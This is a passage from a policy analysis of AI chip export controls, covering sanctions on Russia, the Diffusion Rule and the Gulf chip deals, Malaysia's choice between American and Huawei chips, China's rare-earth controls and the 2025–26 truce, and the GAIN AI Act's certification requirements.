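| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority goods from outside the coalition | Same exporters' prices elsewhere, before and after the invasion | 122% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods from China, 2025 | Price paid by China's other customers | About 300% |
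| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods from all suppliers | Price paid by all other importers | Under 50% for most of the war |

The last two rows are compatible because Chinese goods are often cheaper than the world average. Suppose China's other customers pay $10 for a bearing, while the world average is $30. If Russia pays China $40, it pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average.

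These figures are averages per item or per kilogram, so they also rise if Russia starts buying better models. Risinger and Hilgenstock warned that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme values. They also found that in 2021 Russia was already paying China more than other customers did, so the embargo cannot explain the whole 300%.

The breakdown by product suggests that the price premium Russia pays depends more on whether it has other suppliers than on a product's military value. The premium on Chinese machine tools was near 300% in 2025, because Russia had bought most of its tools from coalition countries and had almost no other suppliers. Chips and radio equipment had the smallest premiums, although chips are the coalition's highest priority. Chips are small, and many dealers in Hong Kong sell them.

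### Threatening the banks

Primary sanctions restrict the sanctioning country's own citizens and companies. Secondary sanctions punish foreigners for dealing with the target, as many of the 2018 penalties on Iran did. In December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorized secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Few banks would risk losing access to dollar payments to earn fees from a Russian customer.

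A threat can work quickly, as it did in India. In 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of one tier of high-priority goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banking association to warn its members about payments for these goods. Sales still rose to $137 million in August but fell to $7 million in September, Risinger and colleagues found.

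The executive order did not immediately raise the premium that Russia paid China. This may be because a bank that refuses a payment stops the sale, so the quantity traded falls but no higher price is recorded. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes* found that Russia's restricted industrial imports did fall, from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024, and that even China was scaling back.

Traders also react before a penalty arrives. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Threat of Sanctions* that trade with Russia began falling many months before governments restricted it, and that some trade they never restricted fell too. But the effect can fade. BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) reports that China's total trade with Russia shrank in 2025 but grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026. That total covers all goods,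 so it doesn't show that banks have become more willing to finance military ones.

### Why AI chips are a separate case

Most of the chips that investigators find in Russian missiles and drones are inexpensive and widely sold. The average chip shipment in Miller's data weighed 2.5 kilograms and would have cost about $3,500 in 2022. A server with eight AI chips weighs more than 100 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large model needs many such servers in one place.

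A markup also matters more to an AI developer than to an arms factory. If the chips in a missile cost $500, doubling their price adds $500 to a weapon that may cost $1 million. Doubling the price of 10,000 AI chips from $30,000 each adds $300 million to the cost of a data center.

Russia depended on Nvidia before the war. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, built its Christofari supercomputer with Nvidia, according to *Russia’s Semiconductor Catastrophe*. Since August 2022, the US has required a license to export some Nvidia chips to Russia. Russian engineers can't easily design replacements because they have lost access to TSMC and most other foreign manufacturers.

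The trade studies don't show how many AI chips have reached Russia despite the sanctions, because their product categories mix AI chips with ordinary processors. Even the count of ordinary processors is unreliable. Recorded imports fell from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, but one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 that year, according to TechSpot.

The effect of sanctions on Russian AI is hard to separate from the damage to Russian technology in general. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had relied on sanctioned imports lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Both figures cover all sanctioned goods, not just AI chips.

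### How far the lesson carries to China

Cutting off Russia cost chip companies little. Russia imported about $1.25 billion of integrated circuits in 2020, according to the defense website War on the Rocks. Nvidia's revenue from China in its 2025 fiscal year was nearly 14 times as large. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia bought a negligible share of the coalition's high-priority exports even before the war, while China buys a large share. An equally broad embargo on China would therefore cost coalition firms far more, and their governments would face more pressure to make exceptions.

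Russia could also turn to China, a neighbor with a huge electronics trade and a government that tolerated the resale of Western chips. China has no comparable supplier outside the coalition, so its companies have to smuggle AI chips or rent them abroad, often in smaller countries more exposed to American pressure. A ban on AI chips should also be easier to enforce at the source than a ban on the simple parts found in weapons, because so few companies make AI chips.

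Secondary sanctions would be harder to use, though. Indian banks could give up their Russian business at little cost, but China's largest banks finance much of the world's trade, including trade with the United States. Cutting them off would hurt American companies too, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

Russia and China differ most in which chips they can make for themselves. Russian factories work at 65 nanometers, about 15 years behind the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). China's Huawei already sells AI chips that can do some of the same work as Nvidia's. A Chinese company has little reason to pay more for a smuggled chip than the same work would cost on Huawei's, which limits the markup on smuggled chips. That limit will fall as Chinese chips improve.

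An embargo can also help domestic chipmakers improve faster by giving them a captive market. Miller found little evidence that Russian chipmakers had expanded, probably because export controls kept Western tools and materials from them. China starts with a much larger chip industry, so its ability to replace the chips it can't buy depends heavily on which manufacturing tools it can still get.

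## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

A government that can withhold chips can also trade access to them for something it wants. The Biden administration tried to do this through a single worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. It issued the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May and instead negotiated with countries one at a time, starting with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

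### Three tiers of countries

The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to most of the world, with terms that varied by country. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan and Britain, were exempt. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, still faced a presumption of denial. *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025) counts about 150 countries between these two groups. BIS would presume approval for sales to each of these countries until the country reached a cap on total compute, and would then refuse further sales.

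In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The administration wanted to keep the data centers that train such models in the United States and closely allied countries, and to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it. It exempted models with openly published weights.

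### What the cap allowed

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's analysis. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a country that bought only H100s could have:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ chips}$$

A government that made satisfactory security commitments to Washington could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Because BIS had set the cap in TPP, newer chips used it up faster:

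| Chip | TPP | Chips under the basic cap | Chips under the doubled cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 99,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 43,900 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 14,600 | 29,300 |

Every middle-tier country had the same cap, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could buy no more chips than Iceland, with about 400,000.

Chips for data-center operators that BIS had approved did not count toward the cap. A company from the United States or another top-tier country could apply to be a "universal" operator and build in most of the world without further licenses. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier. American operators also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore put up to 70,000 in a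 middle-tier country such as Malaysia, but no more than 250,000 in all such countries combined.

Companies from middle-tier countries could apply to be "national" operators. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A country with one such operator and three American cloud companies of the size in the example could host about 580,000 chips, nearly 12 times the basic cap in H100s.

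The low cap gave operators a reason to seek approval, and approval came with conditions. Applicants had to meet standards for ownership, personnel, supply chains and cybersecurity, including the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud data, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. (The GAIN AI Act, Senator Banks's bill, would also exempt trusted operators.)

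### Why the rule failed

Nvidia opposed the rule publicly, and Zipp quoted an unnamed major AI chip company calling the controls "misguided." Sellers had a commercial objection, since the rule limited sales in countries that were not adversaries. The tiers also offended allies. Germany and France were in the top tier, but Poland and Portugal, which belong to the European Union and NATO, were in the middle one. Countries planning data centers for the 2030s had a practical complaint too, because BIS had not set allocations beyond 2027.

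David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that restrictions would push countries toward Huawei. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had wrongly assumed China couldn't make enough chips to export. At the time, that assumption was closer to the truth than Sacks allowed. The Institute for Progress estimates that China's output in 2025 was still tiny compared with America's, which left China little to sell abroad. Sacks's warning has since become more plausible because Huawei has begun competing for government projects in Malaysia and Egypt.

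BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, shortly before companies had to start complying. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the 18 months between, the law firm wrote, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

### Promises, licenses and deliveries in the Gulf

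The deals with the Gulf states began during Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States and start with a 1-gigawatt data center. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

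That same day, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy far fewer chips, up to 35,000 GB300s each, Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. The GB300 is a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own central processors. Humain's newest project has about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would fill about a tenth of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and the full campus could hold about 1.6 million.

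The approvals were also below what the Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national operator buy. If each GB300 has the TPP of a B300, 35,000 of them equal about 119,000 H100s. That exceeds even the rule's doubled country cap but is less than half of the operator's limit.

BIS made its larger concession to the UAE in July 2026, when it let the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and many American companies operating there receive AI chips without a license. The exemption does not cover other state-owned corporations, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

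In November 2026, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 to data centers that American companies run there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal limits the number of chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited their total processing performance (TPP). Because each generation of chips is faster, a fixed number of chips provides more compute over time, while a fixed amount of TPP allows fewer chips. If Qatar bought only B300s, 300,000 of them would have about 20 times the TPP allowed under the Diffusion Rule's basic cap, and chips released by 2028 will be faster.

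| Country | Plans | US authorization | Known progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no license needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | No published delivery total |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | AMD systems running; about 27,000 more Nvidia GPUs planned in phases |
| Qatar | National AI company and American-run data centers | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Deal announced November 23, 2026 |

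Neither Washington nor the Gulf companies appear to have published totals for chips delivered. The clearest evidence that chips are in use comes from Saudi Arabia, where AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain scheduled its latest Nvidia project to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027.

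### What Washington asked for

Under the Diffusion Rule, the United States had offered chips in exchange for security. The Gulf deals kept security conditions but added investment and, in the UAE's case, military cooperation. The UAE has promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, and it reaffirmed that commitment when the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the license requirement. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the Qatar deal as a follow-up to Trump's May 2025 deal there, which the department valued at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes investment in the American economy.

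Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, reported that BIS also cited the UAE's "key role" during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. This makes the chips partly a reward for help in a war. That help may be valuable to Washington, but like Nvidia's promised 15% payment on H20 sales, it does nothing to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

The security terms are harder to judge because the governments have published few details. Qatar must meet requirements on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Before the deal, G42 had already decided to drop Huawei. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

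G42 also has to keep Washington satisfied. Its exemption and Core42's expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. This fits Mattone's (2026) report in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 must become an American company within nine months.

### Do the deals bind partners or give chips away?

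Supporters of the deals expect them to tie the Gulf to American technology. Engineers who have written software for Nvidia's chips would have to rework much of it for Huawei's, and a data center needs new chips every few years, so a country that starts with Nvidia has reason to keep buying from Nvidia. Washington also keeps some leverage after the first delivery because it can block later ones.

American companies can also come to depend on data centers in the Gulf. Of the 84 megawatts Humain is adding, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Relying on them would make it harder for Washington to cut off chip supplies to the region. The Diffusion Rule would have limited that dependence by forcing American operators to keep half of their chips in the United States.

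Critics object that the deals send scarce chips abroad, so American data centers may wait longer for theirs. Matching investment doesn't solve this, because an Emirati fund can pay for a building in Texas without increasing the supply of chips to put in it. The objection depends on a shortage, but in July 2025 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The objection is also weaker when Americans use the exported chips, as with Humain's 50 megawatts.

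The other risk is that China obtains the chips or access to their computing power. Mattone reported that critics feared the UAE could rent capacity to Beijing. A few huge, closely watched sites may be easier to inspect than many small resellers, but a customer can hide its ownership behind an intermediary, and one large contract could supply a lot of compute. The Gulf deals therefore depend heavily on customer checks that outsiders cannot yet evaluate.

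Worries about diversion elsewhere have so far not changed policy toward the Gulf. On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to American chips and requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Commerce announced the Qatar deal a week after the rule's release.

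### Malaysia buys from both sides

Malaysia has tried to avoid choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. By September 2026, it was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project costing 2 billion ringgit, or about $480 million. The chip has about three-quarters of the H200's total processing performance. State-linked Telekom Malaysia would manage the project, which is meant to give the government more control over national data. Choosing Huawei would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The year before, US officials had warned Malaysia against buying these chips.

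In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for an American role in Malaysia's AI project, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Rubio argued that Malaysia could make room for Americans, just as it had for Huawei in its second 5G network after the Swedish company Ericsson won the contract. He proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and Washington offered $50 million, according to an account of the same report in 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026). People familiar with the talks said that Malaysia disliked the request but planned to accept it and build two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

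The episode only partly supports Sacks's argument. Huawei was credible enough to draw a counteroffer from Washington, and it is also bidding for an Egyptian government data center, where the Trump administration has been preparing a rival bid, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. But American quotas can't explain why Malaysia turned to Huawei, because it did so more than a year after Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule and two months before the new license requirement. Even under the old cap, Malaysia could have bought 49,900 H100s, about three times as many as its entire project budget would buy at $30,000 each.

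The November rule may still give Malaysia more reason to hedge. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centers (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). American companies are exempt from the new license requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, so the rule favors them over Malaysian operators.

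Two systems will probably cost Malaysia more than one, but they reduce its dependence on either supplier. The original plan was to put all government data, including classified material, on a single platform. Officials are now working out how the two will work together and which data each will hold.

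## China's rare-earth controls of October 2025

China can withhold materials that chip factories need, although it cannot cut off the world's supply of advanced AI chips. On October 9, 2025, ten days after the United States extended the reach of its Entity List, China announced rare-earth controls that applied even to some goods made in other countries. By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures.

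Most of the 17 rare-earth metals are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and polluting. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use several of the metals in strong, compact magnets, and adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets from weakening when hot.

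### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered a company and its branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm under another name and keep buying American goods until BIS found that firm and listed it too. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it often had to publish new rules to add such affiliates and that their owners could always create more.

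The Affiliates Rule, in force from September 29, automatically applied the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. The rule combined listed companies' stakes, so it covered a chipmaker owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. It also applied to indirect ownership. If a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of a factory, the rule covered the factory, even though the listed company's effective share of it was only 25%.

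BIS took the 50% test from the Treasury, which had long used it for financial sanctions. Exporters now had to find out who owned a customer as well as check its name against a list. If they couldn't determine the ownership, they had to resolve the doubt, find an exemption or apply for a license. The rule also made them liable for honest mistakes.

Estimates of how many firms the rule reached come mostly from companies that sell ownership data. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities, including some that have since closed, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. Huawei alone had 131 subsidiaries outside the list in the summer of 2025, according to The Wire China. Another data company, Kharon, expected the rule to affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. The rule therefore probably reached between a few thousand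 and 20,000 active Chinese firms.

When BIS later suspended the rule for a year, it estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications, or only about one for every 80 firms in WireScreen's count. Many of the subsidiaries presumably bought no controlled American goods, and exporters who expected a refusal may have dropped a customer without applying.

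### Beijing's earlier controls

China had started building its own licensing system two years earlier. In August 2023, ten months after the first general US rule on AI chips, it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment. In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, Beijing largely banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond.

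In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the Trump administration, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). Beijing also sent letters telling South Korean manufacturers that relied on Chinese rare earths not to sell equipment containing the heavier ones to American military contractors, according to Korean reports cited by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy. China was already trying to control goods made outside its borders, but it had not yet published a rule for doing so.

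### A license for traces of Chinese metal

The October 9 measures added five rare earths to the seven already under license and restricted refining equipment, some lithium batteries and synthetic diamonds. The most far-reaching measure, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), listed certain magnets, components containing them and materials for coating chips. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export these from one foreign country to another if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would also need permission if the maker had used Chinese technology to refine rare earths or produce magnets.

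A German firm selling a $20,000 motor to a customer in Taiwan, for example, would have needed a Chinese license if the motor contained $20 worth of the listed metals. The notice's compliance guide applied the same test to larger products built from such parts, but a $100 million machine would have needed a license only if it contained at least $100,000 worth. The rule would therefore have affected components and spare parts most.

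Beijing would refuse licenses, in principle, for foreign military users and for companies on its own control lists. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, equipment and materials for making those chips, or AI with potential military uses. The 14-nanometer limit covered TSMC's 4-nanometer process, so Beijing would have been able to approve or refuse some of the supplies for the factories that make Nvidia's AI chips.

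Jones Day (2025), a law firm, described the notice as China's first use of its own versions of the foreign direct product rule and the "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign goods with enough controlled content. The parallels with American rules go further:

| Feature | American version | China's October version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Usually applies above 25% of a product's value | Applies from 0.1% |
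| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Reaches chips made with American software or tools | Reaches products made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | At least 50% ownership | At least 50% ownership |
| Chips singled out | Logic at 14 or 16 nanometers and below; flash memory with at least 128 layers | Logic at 14 nanometers and below; memory with at least 256 layers |
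| Help from citizens | Americans need a license to support advanced chipmaking in China | Chinese citizens need a license to support rare-earth mining, refining or magnet-making abroad |

The Chinese system would also have given Beijing information about foreign supply chains, which is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Each seller had to declare to the next buyer what share of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths, and license applications would have shown officials which foreign firms supplied one another.

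### Where chipmaking depends on rare earths

AI chips contain very small amounts of rare earths, but the machines that make them need several. According to Geopolitechs, lithography machines and ion implanters use magnets strengthened with dysprosium. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Yttrium compounds line the chambers of plasma etchers because they resist the fluorine plasma that corrodes other materials. Factories also coat wafers with thin films using atoms from blocks of rare-earth metal called sputtering targets.

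The analyst Jacob Feldgoise told The Japan Times (2025) that the controls would probably most affect chipmakers that use rare-earth chemicals in production and toolmakers that build rare-earth magnets into their equipment. According to a person familiar with ASML, cited by Geopolitechs, the company was among the exposed toolmakers and was lobbying Dutch and American officials for alternatives.

A refusal by Beijing would have taken time to affect data centers. Chip factories could have kept running until they ran out of spare parts and materials, and chips already in use would not have been affected. Toolmakers can also stockpile rare earths more cheaply than a Chinese company can stockpile AI chips, because they need small amounts and the metals don't become obsolete. But a missing part worth a few dollars can delay a machine worth millions, and a company can't solve that by paying more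 if Beijing won't license the sale.

### From tariff threats to a truce

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman presented the October measures partly as a response to the Affiliates Rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). But Beijing probably already had the plan and used the rule as an occasion to carry it out. China had adopted the regulation that allowed it to control foreign-made goods a year earlier, and most of the ten days between the rule and the measures fell in a national holiday. Other U.S. provocations included new fees on Chinese ships and the addition of 23 Chinese entities to the Entity List on September 12.

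*Neither Rare Nor Earth* (Hodgson, 2025) reports that President Trump threatened within days to put 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, but that both sides soon softened their language. China meanwhile announced port fees on American ships and opened an antitrust investigation of the chip designer Qualcomm. It was also tightening customs inspections to stop companies from importing Nvidia's chips.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Ganglani reported that Trump agreed to lower some tariffs, and that Xi agreed to pause the new rare-earth controls, buy soybeans and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

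Neither of the suspended measures had operated in full. The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, during which a temporary license exempted many dealings in allied countries, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). China's controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, and Beijing suspended them on November 7. The controls that had done most of the damage stayed in place on both sides:

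| Measure | In force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 29 to November 10, 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October rare-earth controls | Only in part, before the November 2025 suspension | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 to November 2025 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
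| China's licenses for seven rare earths | Since April 2025 | Still in force |
| US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Since 2022 | Still in force, with changes |

### Two more months

BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 10, 2026, when it would return automatically unless officials acted. They did so on September 23. As Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would extend the truce to January 10, 2027. ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as wanting to see "if we could do a bigger deal" instead of "a series of smaller things." He said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million metric tons of soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

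The summit changed little about export controls except the date. The two sides agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and planned to communicate about AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Bessent had discussed with Chinese leaders a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

Both governments carried out the extension in November. BIS moved its deadline first, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry followed on November 9 with a short statement that gave no details beyond the new date.

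Each side nevertheless prepared or adopted new controls around the same time. On October 16, China proposed restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's October report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would apply to running a restricted model on servers abroad but not to offering it to foreigners through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public, so foreign companies could keep using the Chinese models they have downloaded. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

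This draft extends a pattern that began with gallium. Beijing first controlled raw materials leaving China, then foreign goods made with them, and now proposes to control knowledge and software. The proposed controls resemble the Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights. They would give China less leverage than the rare-earth controls, because users abroad can use American models instead, while most of the world's refined rare earths come from China.

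On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, BIS released its rule on remote access and on chips bound for Southeast Asia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction." The Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). It brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

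### Testing the case for mutual deterrence

Many people read the truce as mutual deterrence, in which each government holds back because it knows the other can hurt it. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is good evidence for this. In September 2025, BIS wrote that national security required the rule or a stricter one. BIS suspended the rule six weeks after it took effect. American businesses had reasons to dislike the ownership checks, but BIS knew about those reasons when it issued the rule, and the main change since then was China's threat.

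Washington also reportedly held back some controls. Geopolitechs relays media claims that the White House told the Commerce Department to hold off on new technology restrictions during the 2025 trade talks. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that, to protect the truce, the administration had shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign and planned no major new export controls. Such reports rely on unnamed officials, and an unissued rule leaves little public evidence.

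Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, complained before the September 2026 summit that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls," according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the "most rigorous export control regime in modern history." Schumer's charge applies more to the Affiliates Rule than to the controls on Nvidia's best chips, which have survived every round of talks.

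The timeline fits poorly with a simple theory of deterrence, however, because BIS issued the Affiliates Rule five months after China had shown in April 2025 that it could disrupt American factories. Washington may have underestimated the response, or its agencies may not have coordinated, which would weaken deterrence because one office could break another's promise. Geopolitechs noted that shortly before the rule appeared, Bessent had reportedly promised China no new technology restrictions.

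The November 2026 rule is a second counterexample, but China's response to it also showed restraint. Beijing protested and, about a week later, extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It could have let the suspension lapse. The new US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to chips through other countries, whereas the Affiliates Rule had directly affected thousands of firms in China. Each government seems to tolerate smaller moves while avoiding ones large enough to bring back the measures of October 2025.

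Washington also had other reasons for restraint, including soybean sales, a trade deal and Nvidia's desire for access to the Chinese market. These would have led to some of the same decisions even if China had no rare earths. The record supports a modest version of the claim, that China's controls gave Washington more to lose from imposing large new restrictions and helped reverse one of them. They have not forced Washington to give up its existing chip controls. That may still suit Beijing, since analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026 while Xi had strengthened his position.

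### How long China's hold can last

Skeptics of China's leverage argue that using it encourages other countries to find new suppliers. In July 2025, MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, announced a deal that would make the Pentagon its largest shareholder. The Pentagon would also guarantee the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, so that Chinese producers could not drive it out of business by cutting prices. MP planned to open a new plant in 2028 that would raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 metric tons a year.

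Even rapid growth outside China would take a long time to change the overall balance. If China refines 90 of every 100 tons today and the rest of the world doubles its output from 10 to 20, China's share falls only to 82%:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 20} \approx 0.82$$

Supply also differs between the metals, which the totals don't show. MP's mine is rich in neodymium, the main rare earth in most magnets, but poor in dysprosium and terbium. Caixin Global (2025) put China's share of medium and heavy rare earths, the group that includes those two, at roughly 80%. A new American magnet plant may therefore still need dysprosium and terbium from China, or from a new source in another country, to make heat-resistant magnets.

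Chipmakers could end their dependence on Chinese rare earths sooner than carmakers or the arms industry because they need so little. A modest refinery outside China, together with a stockpile, might cover their most critical uses long before non-Chinese supply could meet world demand. Beijing's threat to AI chip production could then fade while its threat to car factories remained, so Washington would still have to consider the harm to those factories before adding a chip control.

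## The GAIN AI Act, one senator's bill

In the autumn of 2025, while the Trump administration was negotiating its truce with China, Senator Jim Banks tried to get Congress to tighten the controls on AI chips. His Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have let Nvidia and its competitors sell advanced chips to China only after offering them to American customers. The Senate approved the measure in October as part of the annual defense bill, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it in December. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that set some similar conditions on sales to China.

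### What a seller would have to certify

Banks introduced the most detailed version of the bill, S. 3150, on November 6, 2025. It covers advanced chips designed or marketed for data centers, which leaves out gaming cards. Besides the familiar thresholds for TPP and performance density, it sets thresholds for memory bandwidth and connection speed. The memory threshold of 1,400 gigabytes a second means the bill covers the H20, which has almost three times that bandwidth.

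A seller would need a license to supply these chips to a company in a country of concern, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one. About two dozen countries are on the list. To apply, the seller would have to certify five things:

1. It publicly announced that the chips were for sale and gave American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them.
2. It gave preference to any American buyer that requested some or all of the chips and took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
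3. It has no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that depends on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply.
4. It cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will cause such a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for American customers, in the 12 months after export.
5. It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

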